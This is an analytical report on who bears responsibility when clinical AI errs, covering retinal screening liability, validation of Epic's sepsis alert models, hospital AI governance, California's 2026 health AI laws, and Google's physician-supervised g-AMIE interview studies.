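The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, but this figure does not show how many patients each clinic tests. Digital Diagnostics has also studied a cheaper handheld version at eight primary care practices. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* explains that this version needs only one photograph per eye, but that photograph has less contrast and covers less of the retina.

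Other companies now sell similar tests. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that EyeArt, which the FDA cleared in 2020, detected 95.7% of the retinopathy that needed referral in 30,405 screening episodes from the English national programme. This result can't be compared directly with IDx-DR's, because the two studies defined and graded the disease differently. The makers of a third system, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, reported three studies totalling more than 1,200 patients in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (August 2026).

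The best evidence of benefit concerns attendance. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a randomised trial, ACCESS, in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. Those who tested positive still had to see a specialist. The same paper notes that without a clinician, the system loses any continual feedback on its errors. If the software misses the bus driver's disease, the clinic may not find out until his sight blurs, and the manufacturer may never find out.

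### Why the manufacturer accepted liability

*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls the manufacturer's acceptance of liability by contract innovative but exceptional. The likely commercial reason is that a family doctor who cannot read a retinal photograph cannot catch the software's mistakes, so she would be unwise to buy a test that made her liable for them. The manufacturer knows the error rate better and can spread the cost of mistakes over every clinic that uses the system. There was also pressure from the medical profession. Nashville Medical News reported an earlier AMA policy that developers of autonomous AI must accept liability for its failures.

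The manufacturer's promise covers the system's performance, but the clinic is still responsible for choosing suitable patients, taking usable photographs, and making sure that patients with positive results see a specialist. Patient selection matters because the trial excluded anyone who already had persistent blurred vision or floaters.

The clinic should also tell patients what the test does not look for. The software was not designed to find glaucoma, and in the trial it flagged only five of the 11 patients who had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of the disease. A patient who hears that his eyes are clear may skip the ordinary eye exam that would have found glaucoma.

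### UpDoc and limits set by a clinician

UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, gives insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. The clinician sets the targets and limits, and the software can withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help, as a physician explains in Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. UpDoc also orders laboratory tests and checks in with patients between visits, and major health systems already use it, according to *Session 2 AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026), conference slides from BOC, a body that certifies athletic trainers.

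Liability is harder to assign for insulin-dosing software than for the eye test. Suppose a physician sets a blood-sugar target and a maximum of 40 units of insulin a day for a frail 82-year-old man. The software raises his dose to 38 units, and he collapses with low blood sugar. If the software miscalculated the dose from his readings, the manufacturer is responsible, as it would be for a misread retina. If the software calculated correctly but the target was too strict for a man of his age, the harm came from the physician's choice of target. A manufacturer could reasonably promise to pay for harm caused by a miscalculation but not for harm caused by the physician's target.

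### Why liability should follow control

These arrangements rest on an argument that applies well beyond eye tests:

1. Liability should compensate the injured patient and give somebody a reason to prevent the next injury.
2. Only a party that can change the risk can act on that reason.
3. The manufacturer of an autonomous system chooses the training data, the threshold and the updates, while the clinician cannot check individual results.
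4. The manufacturer should therefore pay for the system's errors, and the clinic should pay for errors in the steps that it controls.

The AMA's October framework uses much the same test. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, told TechNation that placing all the liability on the end user "seems misguided", because the developer, the vendor or the organisation that bought the software is often better able to deal with the problem.

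The third premise is a factual claim that is not true of every system. It holds for retinal photographs, which the family doctor cannot read, but is weaker for a drug-interaction warning, which she can look up in two minutes. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, slides from an insurance provider for nurses, treats the opportunity to catch an error as one of the main influences on legal risk. That opportunity depends partly on how much time people have and how closely the output is tied to an action.

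The argument also guards against what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in a partly automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology, despite having had little control over it. The nurse who dismissed the twentieth sepsis alert of her shift is at risk of this. So is a physician who must sign hundreds of results. Her signature makes her someone to blame, but it does little to protect patients because she cannot check the results and automation bias makes her likely to accept them.

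### One missed diagnosis with three possible causes

Suppose the bus driver already has swelling at the centre of his retina when he has his eye test in March. The following February he can no longer read his dashboard, and a specialist finds that the swelling has permanently damaged his sight.

If the photographs were good and the software missed the disease, the manufacturer should pay, because the assistant and the doctor did their jobs and neither could have seen the error.

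Suppose the man has an early cataract, the software rejected three sets of his photographs, and the assistant, who had a full waiting room, sent him home without trying the drops. The clinic should pay, because it controlled the staffing and the procedure. It should also have referred him, since 10 of the 33 patients in the trial whose photographs the software could not use had the disease. If the image-quality algorithm had instead accepted a blurred photograph, the error would be the manufacturer's, even though the assistant took the photograph, because the manufacturer built the algorithm so that staff with four hours of training could rely on it.

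If the software detected the disease and the result reached his record, but nobody booked an appointment, the clinic is at fault. If the clinic did book appointments and he missed two, he is partly responsible.

The control argument gives a sensible answer in each version, but someone must first establish which version happened. The bus driver knows only that he had a test and later lost some of his sight. The clinic and the manufacturer hold the photographs, quality scores and referral log, and each gains by blaming the other. Dividing liability by control could therefore leave him worse off than a cruder rule under which one party always paid. The law could reduce this problem by letting him claim the full amount from either party if both contributed to the harm, and leaving them to divide the bill. Requiring both to keep the images and logs would also help.

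### The AMA's November policy

On 9 November 2026 the AMA's policymaking body, the House of Delegates, adopted a position on liability. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the AMA will seek laws to protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation. It also wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable instead of the physician when a defective product harms a patient. Вести.ru's *Axios*, a Russian summary of an Axios report, adds that institutions would be liable if they required their staff to use AI.

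The policy followed a liability framework that the AMA published on 29 October. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. It also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which can require a clinic to cover the vendor's losses.

The AMA has an interest in this policy because it represents the physicians whom patients would otherwise sue. In an AMA survey (2026), 81% of physicians said they used AI in their practices, and they ranked clear liability rules first among the regulatory actions that would increase their trust in it. The policy may be right despite this interest, but each part of it needs to be checked against the control argument.

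The protection for declining AI advice seems too broad. If the eye test reports disease and the family doctor ignores it, she is the one person who could have prevented the harm, and she should answer for it. The AMA is reasonably concerned that physicians may follow bad advice against their own judgement because departing from it would look worse in court. A narrower rule could protect a physician who had a sound reason for declining and recorded it at the time.

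A test with 87% sensitivity misses about one diseased patient in eight even when it works as the manufacturer claims, so a court might decide that a miss does not make the test "defective". If the law also protected the physician, the bus driver could have no one to claim from. The manufacturer's contractual promise might solve this, but only if its wording covers ordinary misses as well as malfunctions.

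The policy also fits awkwardly with the AMA's wish to keep AI under physicians' authority, which its delegates restated in June, according to the AMA. Physicians who keep that authority keep much of the control and, by the AMA's October test, some accountability. The Federation of State Medical Boards went further in its report on AI (FSMB 2024). In the report, as quoted by JD Supra, the physician is "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and should be accountable for any harm, though how far a board should go depends on the context.

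The two organisations have since worked on the question together, and on 12 November they released the proceedings of a joint forum on accountability. *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI*, the announcement as reposted by cfelixcpa (2026), lists modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce among the themes. The proceedings are not binding. State boards may get something more usable from the federation's own working group, which is to draft recommendations or model guidelines for them, according to *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (FSMB, 2026).

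### Objections to making manufacturers pay

A manufacturer that is liable for missed disease, but not for false alarms, has a reason to lower the threshold so that the software flags more people. Its legal costs would fall, while patients and eye clinics would pay for the extra appointments. The FDA partly guards against this by reviewing specificity as well as sensitivity, but buyers should also track the false alarm rate after installation.

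A manufacturer's promise to cover liability also depends on its ability to pay. NSO advises buyers to negotiate for indemnification and adequate developer insurance, and to ask the developer to waive disclaimers in the terms of service. A large hospital chain may get all of this, but a practice with three doctors probably has to accept the standard contract. The law firm ArentFox Schiff warns in *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* that vendors may resist broad indemnities. Digital Diagnostics sells a narrow test with a measured error rate, which makes its risk easier to insure than that of a general-purpose chatbot.

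### What courts and legislatures have decided

No US court appears to have published a ruling on who pays when an autonomous diagnostic system misses a disease. Lawyers therefore argue from cases about other devices, which raise the problem of pre-emption, in which federal law overrides a patient's claim under state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, bars most state claims that a device was unsafe. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims over a device that the FDA cleared because it resembled an older one. IDx-DR came through a third route, De Novo, which the FDA uses for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The Supreme Court has not decided how pre-emption applies to that route.

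Legislatures are moving sooner. New California laws will make hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, accountable for how AI behaves in clinical care, according to Pitts and Hennessy's *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* (2026). Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) explains that the European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats companies that build AI into medical devices as manufacturers. The directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Injured patients must prove that the product was defective, but not that anyone was negligent, and a court can presume a defect when the technical evidence is too complex for them to prove one. A European bus driver would therefore still face the question of whether a miss within the stated error rate is a defect.

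## Sepsis alerts and the hospital's responsibility

A hospital that buys a sepsis alert has to choose the threshold, decide who receives the warnings and find people to act on them. It therefore has much more influence over whether the software helps anyone than a clinic has with the eye test, which comes as a finished product with a threshold that the manufacturer chose and the FDA reviewed.

Sepsis can damage the body's organs, and the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* cites a federal estimate that one in three patients who die in a hospital has it. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites studies linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. But signs of sepsis such as a fast pulse and a high temperature have many other causes, so clinicians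 often can't tell at the time whether a patient has it.

### From a score to an alert

One of the most widely used sepsis alerts comes from Epic Systems, a leading US supplier of electronic health records. The software calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. The current version uses age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, drugs given and nurses' assessments. When a score reaches the hospital's threshold, a warning appears in the patient's chart or goes to someone's phone.

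The 61-year-old woman in hospital with a kidney infection has a score of 4 at noon. At two o'clock the laboratory reports a high white-cell count, her score rises to 8, and her nurse's phone buzzes because the hospital set the alert threshold at 6. The nurse has to leave another patient, recheck the woman's pulse and blood pressure, and decide whether to call a physician. Even if the nurse decides the woman is stable, the score may still be 8 fifteen minutes later, in which case the phone buzzes again unless the hospital has silenced repeat alerts.

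### The Michigan test of 2021

Hundreds of US hospitals installed the first version of Epic's model. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* notes that the model did not have to go through FDA review and that no formal system monitored its performance across hospitals. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The results below are for a threshold of 6.

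| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The software missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It flagged 18% of all hospital stays, and only 12% of those involved sepsis. Even if staff responded only to the first alert for each patient, they would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case.

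The alerts were less useful than that ratio suggests, because clinicians had already given prompt antibiotics to most of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the software flagged. Only 183 had not received them in time, so the software flagged 38 patients (6,971 in total, divided by 183) for each one whom an alert might have helped.

The study also reported the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. Hospital Pharmacy Europe described these figures as the share of sepsis cases identified, which makes the software look almost twice as sensitive as it was.

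Karandeep Singh, a physician on the Michigan team, traced the gap to two of Epic's choices. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic's definition was of little use to a hospital, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

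A model that learns from clinicians' actions can end up detecting what they already suspect. The first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults. The model seemed accurate when the researchers counted predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, by which time someone already suspected it. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found that the median warning staff got in two county emergency departments was zero minutes.

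### What Epic changed

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it began work on a new sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). The new model, released in 2022, uses the current international definition of sepsis, which requires signs of organ damage as well as a suspected infection. It also uses a different kind of algorithm, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients.

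*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems. This version outperformed the first at all four. To compare the sites, the researchers found the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
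|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case developing within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Median warning before clinicians acted, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

If staff respond once to each patient, they assess four to eight patients for every true case. If they respond every time a score is above the threshold, they handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that develops in the next 12 hours. At five minutes an alert, that takes 1 hour 45 minutes to almost 3 hours of a nurse's time. This could be well worth it if treatment started several hours earlier, but the study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. It also could not count patients whose sepsis nobody treated, because its definition of sepsis required a culture and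 antibiotics.

The thresholds in the second row are the best argument for local testing. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory's nurses would get more false alarms if they used Michigan's 14. The hospital's routines also matter, because the software cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the definition during that gap, and drawing blood sooner would help those patients more than changing the threshold.

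Epic says that 731 hospitals use the second version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still use the first.

### The people who answered the alerts

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built its own system, Sepsis Watch. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* explains that the system's model learned from 42,000 inpatient stays and estimates every hour whether a patient is likely to develop sepsis within four hours. While the model was still in development, a team of clinicians, administrators and data scientists planned what staff would do with its output. They decided to list patients in a web application, which nurses watched and used to call the emergency physician about those at risk. Elish, who came up with the idea of the moral crumple zone, co-wrote the main account, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical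 Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020).

The review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that during a six-month pilot of Sepsis Watch, an average of 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and seven were at high risk. At most 21 patients a day is fewer than one an hour, which leaves a nurse time to read the record and ask the bedside staff what has changed. She may learn that a patient's pulse is fast because he has just used an asthma inhaler. The review says that Sepsis Watch improved care, but the treatment figures it quotes predate the system, so they cannot show an improvement.

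The evidence for another system, COMPOSER, is better. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that mortality fell after the hospital introduced the system. Nurses received the alerts and decided whether to tell a physician, which they did about 55% of the time. The hospital chose nurses because they open patients' charts often, whereas an emergency physician with 15 to 20 patients may not open the right chart in time to see a warning.

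When a nurse relayed an alert, the patient was more likely to get antibiotics promptly, but nurses may have relayed the most obvious cases, which physicians would have treated quickly anyway. The fall in mortality could also have had other causes, because the study compared patients from before and after the change. Still, both hospitals decided in advance who would judge an alert and whom that person would call. A hospital that buys the software without assigning these roles leaves the alerts to whoever happens to be free.

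### What a hospital can do that a nurse cannot

The nurse who dismissed a real alert after nineteen false ones saw too few sepsis cases to measure how good the software was. If she looks after 300 patients in a year and 4% of them develop sepsis, she sees 12 cases. If the software caught 60% of those, the 95% margin of error would be about 28 percentage points in either direction, too wide to tell a good system from a poor one. With the 1,345 cases Michigan had in four months, the margin would be less than three points.

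A hospital has enough cases to run a new model for a few months without showing staff the scores, then compare those scores with what happened to the patients. It can then set the threshold so that its nurses have time to deal with the alerts, and repeat the test after each software update or change in the kind of patients it treats. If the results are bad, the hospital can switch the alert off for everyone, while a nurse can only dismiss one alert at a time.

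Alerts are harder to test once staff can see them. A nurse who gets a warning may ask for a blood culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of how researchers identify sepsis in the records. The alert can therefore make a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their study, although the share of patients with sepsis did not change noticeably after the new version arrived. A hospital can check for the problem by having clinicians who have not seen the scores read a sample of charts.

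Many hospitals have skipped local testing. Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 national survey in *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (2025). Among hospitals that used predictive models, 61% said they had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% said they had tested for bias. Practice may have improved since then, but the hospitals reported these figures themselves, and a "test" could mean anything from a full validation to a brief check.

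### How a hospital AI committee works

*AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), describes how a hospital can organise this work. A committee sets the rules for all clinical AI, and smaller teams apply them to each product. For a sepsis alert, the process would go roughly like this.

1. The hospital enters the alert in a searchable inventory, with its purpose, its intended users and the person accountable for it.
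2. A deployment team prepares the case for using it. The team includes someone who knows the wards and someone who knows the software, even if the hospital bought it from a vendor.
3. That team submits local test results, a list of known weaknesses, such as the missing scores in the first hour, and a plan for training staff.
4. It also proposes limits in advance. For example, the hospital might pause the alert if fewer than one in ten flagged patients turned out to have sepsis, and return to scheduled checks by nurses.
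5. A separate governance team, ideally with no members in common, reviews the plan and reports to the committee.
6. After the launch, named people track the results, investigate incidents and check each update from the vendor.

Bryan Health, one of the paper's examples, divides the review among five groups, which cover clinical matters, IT and security, law, quality and data. Each group has its own 12 questions. A central group first decides whether a product needs all five reviews, so that reviewing a scheduling program does not require answering 60 questions.

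Hospitals usually learn about mistakes from staff, patients and families, but a patient seldom knows that software was involved. Duke has therefore added an AI flag to its ordinary safety incident form. If someone flags the death of the nurse's patient, a clinician who specialises in AI joins the investigation, along with the people responsible for the alert. They could discover that the nurse had received twenty alerts in one shift, which an investigation of her conduct alone might miss.

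The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published guidance in 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The guidance counts unsafe recommendations, declining performance and near misses as safety events, Joyce and colleagues report. Under this definition, a hospital should record that an alert has become less accurate even if no patient has been harmed. But the guidance is voluntary, and the white paper finds that hospitals have not widely adopted any common procedure. One of the white paper's three authors works in Duke Health's AI governance programme, and the paper gives no figures on whether Duke's methods have reduced harm.

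### Small hospitals and shared responsibility

This work requires staff that a rural hospital may not have. Joyce and colleagues warn of an "AI divide" if such hospitals get no technical help. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with higher operating margins, and those that built their own models, were more likely to test models locally.

Small hospitals also have too few cases. With 60 sepsis cases a year, a full year of data would leave a margin of error of about 12 points on the 60% detection rate. Testing for bias would be harder, because those 60 might include only five or six patients from a particular ethnic group. Pooling results with other hospitals could solve this, whereas hiring a data scientist would not. The American College of Radiology already runs a registry that automatically collects results from some imaging AI and sends each participating organisation an analysis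 of its own results. A similar registry for sepsis alerts would be useful, but it would have to record each hospital's threshold and workflow to make comparisons fair.

A hospital with sixty sepsis cases a year averages five a month. A nurse and a physician could read all five charts in an afternoon to see whether each alert came before treatment and why any case went unnoticed. They would not get a precise error rate, but they would find obvious failures. If a hospital cannot spare staff for this review, it has a good reason to leave the alert switched off, particularly since nurses can screen patients without it.

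Another objection is that a committee can spread responsibility so widely that nobody is responsible. The IT department may say that the clinicians approved the threshold, the clinicians may say that they relied on the vendor's figures, and the chair may have moved to another job. Joyce and colleagues accept that clear accountability for each product is often missing. They propose naming individuals for each task and formally replacing them when they leave. Duke gives every AI product a clinical owner and a model owner.

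Naming an owner helps only if that person can raise the threshold or stop the alert without waiting for the committee's next meeting. Otherwise the owner can do no more about the alert than the nurse can. The committee should also look for decisions that are unsafe together. A threshold that produces twenty alerts a shift may be reasonable when each nurse has four patients but not when each has eight, and the person who sets staffing levels may not know about the threshold.

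### California's law and the nurses' demands

The California Nurses Association sponsored a bill on clinical AI in 2026, and its members picketed Kaiser hospitals over AI while the bill awaited the governor's signature, according to KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026). Michelle Gutierrez Vo, the association's president, said that employers were bringing AI into work that belongs to nurses and physicians. World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, a Chinese-language account of a Mercury News story, also reports a complaint by another union, the National Union of Healthcare Workers, alleging that a Kaiser algorithm recommended levels of mental health care without supervision by a licensed clinician. Kaiser replied that its clinicians make care decisions and AI only supports them.

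Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, AB 1979, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) sets out two main rules for health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices:

- They must take reasonable steps to preserve licensed professionals' ability to exercise independent judgement when AI output informs a patient's care.
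- They may not use AI to perform, on its own, clinical functions that the law reserves for licensed people, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing them.

The first rule covers sepsis alerts, because the law's definition includes any AI prediction that helps clinicians decide on diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. The second rule would seem to stop a California clinic from letting software renew prescriptions as planned in Utah's contract with Doctronic. Appointment booking, reminders and similar tasks are exempt.

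The April version of the California Assembly's *AB 1979* (2026) would have required facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output. Associations of physicians, hospitals and technology companies objected to early drafts. Legislators narrowed the wording, and the state's hospital and medical associations ended up neutral. Under the final law, a hospital must give the nurse a real opportunity to disagree with an alert but does not have to ensure that she uses it.

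The law leaves room for argument about what counts as a reasonable step. A hospital could write a policy allowing nurses to override alerts without reducing the number of alerts, though a nurse with thirty seconds for each cannot exercise much judgement. Enforcement may also be awkward. The duty falls on facilities, but Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) explains that violations count as unprofessional conduct, which the medical board and other professional boards police. These boards mainly deal with individual licence holders, who may not control the hospital's software. It is also unclear whether the law bans anything hospitals now do, and neither the bill's author nor the nurses' association gave the Mercury News an example.

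A companion law, SB 503, may do more to make hospitals test their software. From the same date, developers must give hospitals information about training data, performance and bias, and hospitals must monitor the effects of clinical AI and deal with biased results. This makes part of what Joyce and colleagues recommend a legal duty, including for hospitals that struggle to find staff for this work.

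The nurses also wanted protection for individuals, which another bill, AB 2575, would have provided. It would have required employers to tell staff that they could override the software when their professional judgement called for it, and prohibited retaliation against those who did. It would also have limited a legal defence for vendors and hospitals. Suppose the software had given the 61-year-old woman a low score all day, the nurse had relied on it, and the woman had died of sepsis. Neither the vendor nor the hospital could have argued that the nurse's failure to override the score broke the causal link between their own mistake and the death.

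The unions were also defending jobs. Lorena Gonzalez, who heads California's labour federation, said in a statement from National Nurses United (2026) that the bill would ensure AI tools "do not replace our jobs". Keeping those jobs could also help patients, because Duke's system and COMPOSER both relied on nurses to decide which alerts mattered. A hospital that used such software as a reason to employ fewer nurses would lose part of what made the software work.

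Newsom vetoed AB 2575 because he considered its standard of proof impractical and said that the state's labour commissioner, who would have handled complaints, lacked the medical expertise to judge whether a clinician had met the standard of care. He praised the bill's aims and urged legislators to try again. His second objection is reasonable, since the commissioner would have had to decide whether a nurse was right to dismiss an alert. The legislature could address it by having the nursing board decide that question instead.

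## A physician supervising an AI that interviews patients

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), Google researchers tested what they call asynchronous oversight. An AI interviews the patient, and a physician then reads the transcript and a draft note before the patient receives any diagnosis or advice. The physician does not meet the patient, whereas a nurse who receives a sepsis alert can walk to the bedside and look at the patient.

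The system is a version of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), Google's research chatbot for medical interviews. Earlier versions told patients what might be wrong with them. The new version, g-AMIE, has "guardrails" against this, because diagnosis and treatment are work for licensed professionals.

### How g-AMIE prepares a case

Suppose the 61-year-old woman had taken her question about dizziness to g-AMIE instead of an ordinary chatbot.

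1. The software asks about her symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family. After each answer it updates a summary and uses it to choose the next question.
2. Once it has a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks questions that help to tell them apart. It might ask whether she gets dizzy when she stands up, which would suggest low blood pressure, or when she turns her head, which would suggest an inner-ear problem.
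3. It shows her a summary, invites corrections and questions, and tells her that a physician will receive the transcript.
4. Throughout the interview, a second program checks each reply before she sees it and rewrites any that contains individual medical advice. That means a diagnosis, or a recommendation such as a test, drug or lifestyle change, tailored to her. If she asks whether she has a brain tumour, g-AMIE can acknowledge her worry but can't answer.
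5. A third program writes a note in the usual four parts: what the patient reports, any measurements, the likely diagnoses with reasons, and a plan. It also drafts a message to her.
6. A physician opens the note, the message and the transcript on one screen, which the researchers designed with ten outpatient physicians. She can edit the note and the message. She then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

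The message is at A2 on Liu and Liu's scale because the physician must approve it before the patient sees it. But nobody approves the AI's questions, and the physician's decision depends on the patient's answers.

### The test with actors

Vedadi and colleagues used 60 written cases, each with a known diagnosis. Half involved conditions that physician assistants are expected to handle independently under UK guidance, and half did not. An actor played each patient in three text chats, one with g-AMIE, one with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and one with a primary care physician who had recently entered independent practice. Each of the two human groups had 20 clinicians, who worked under the same ban on giving advice as g-AMIE and wrote their own notes and messages.

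Another 20 primary care physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, then reviewed the cases. The researchers told them to act as if they would be responsible for the outcome. Finally, 19 independent physicians rated the results. According to Google's own summary, *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025), the actors, the reviewing physicians and the independent raters did not know who had conducted each interview.

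| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews that avoided individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Listed warning signs covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| First diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewing physician sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

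The actors also preferred g-AMIE, including on empathy. Gemini, the Google model that g-AMIE runs on, scored the first diagnoses against the known answers, but the human raters also judged g-AMIE's diagnoses to be better.

Stutz and Harris acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the clinicians. Physicians learn to test possible diagnoses as they ask questions and to tell the patient what they think, so the rules made them work in an unfamiliar way, by typing and without training. The researchers designed the procedure around what an AI does well. The test also had no group of physicians conducting ordinary consultations, so it can't show whether g-AMIE with a supervisor is better or worse than seeing a doctor. Actors following a script are easier to interview than sick people who forget things or change the subject. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employs its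 authors.

Even the ban on advice is hard to apply consistently. Three medical students who labelled 1,309 turns of earlier AMIE conversations agreed on 80% of them. In the main test, one rater judged each interview and found none in which g-AMIE had definitely given individual advice. In one less certain case, it suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood-pressure readings.

### What the physicians' edits achieved

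Across all three groups, the reviewing physicians saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections they read. They changed the plan most often, typically by adding a test or telling the patient to seek more urgent care. They also shortened g-AMIE's notes, which were much longer than the clinicians' notes.

The independent raters found little benefit from this work. Physicians' edits to g-AMIE's cases improved the diagnosis in four of the 60 and made it worse in 13. Edits to the human groups' cases helped more often, improving 10 diagnoses by nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 12 by early-career physicians. Some of that difference is expected, because a better draft leaves less room for improvement. But the raters thought the reviewing physician had made the right decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases and had failed to edit the message appropriately in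 another 43%.

The study doesn't justify concluding that the physician adds nothing and should be removed. Some of the disagreement was probably about style or purpose, since the reviewing physicians said they had edited with billing and other clinicians in mind as well as the patient. They also consistently corrected details that the software had invented or got wrong. The software made these errors about as often as the clinicians misremembered things. Such errors can affect the diagnosis. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

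A safety check is also mainly meant to catch rare, serious mistakes, and 60 cases are too few to measure how many of those a physician would stop. So the study doesn't show that the physician's approval makes patients safer, and there is separate evidence that clinicians reviewing AI advice often miss errors.

### What the physician can no longer do

The physician still decides what the diagnosis is, what the patient should do and whether the evidence is good enough, and she remains accountable for the result. But she can no longer improve the evidence in the usual way, by asking the patient another question.

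Suppose the woman's transcript says that she feels dizzy "most mornings", and the physician wonders whether she has started taking her tablets at a different time. In a consultation, the physician could ask and find out in ten seconds. In the test, the physician could only send the message as it stood, edit it, or request a new consultation. Vedadi and colleagues interviewed seven of the reviewing physicians, who wanted to be able to phone the patient, arrange tests or call an ambulance. The researchers accept that physicians with those options might have made different decisions. The options would be fairly easy to add, though each phone call would use up some of the time that the system saves.

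The things a physician notices without asking are harder to replace. A patient who says she is fine may be grey and short of breath, or may hesitate before answering a question about alcohol, and a typed transcript shows none of this. Google has since built a video version of AMIE that interprets visual and auditory cues and guides patients through a remote physical examination, and has tested it with actors. The supervising physician benefits from this extra evidence only if she watches the recording, which could take as long as seeing the patient.

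A missing question is also harder to spot than a wrong answer. If g-AMIE never asked the woman about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, the note would not mention them, and the physician would have to think of bleeding herself while reading a fluent explanation of why the blood-pressure tablets are to blame. g-AMIE did cover more of the warning signs than either human group, and a good clinician would not ask about all ten in every case.

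The delay before review could also endanger patients who need emergency care. Under the study's definition, telling a particular patient to go to an emergency department could count as individual advice, so a strict guardrail might block that advice until a physician reviews the case. A real service would need an exception for emergencies or a way to summon a clinician at once. In the test, g-AMIE and both human groups sometimes failed to recommend more urgent care when a patient needed it.

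### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients completed a chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent but non-emergency appointment, and 98 of them attended the appointment. Alphabet funded this study too, and many of its authors work for Google.

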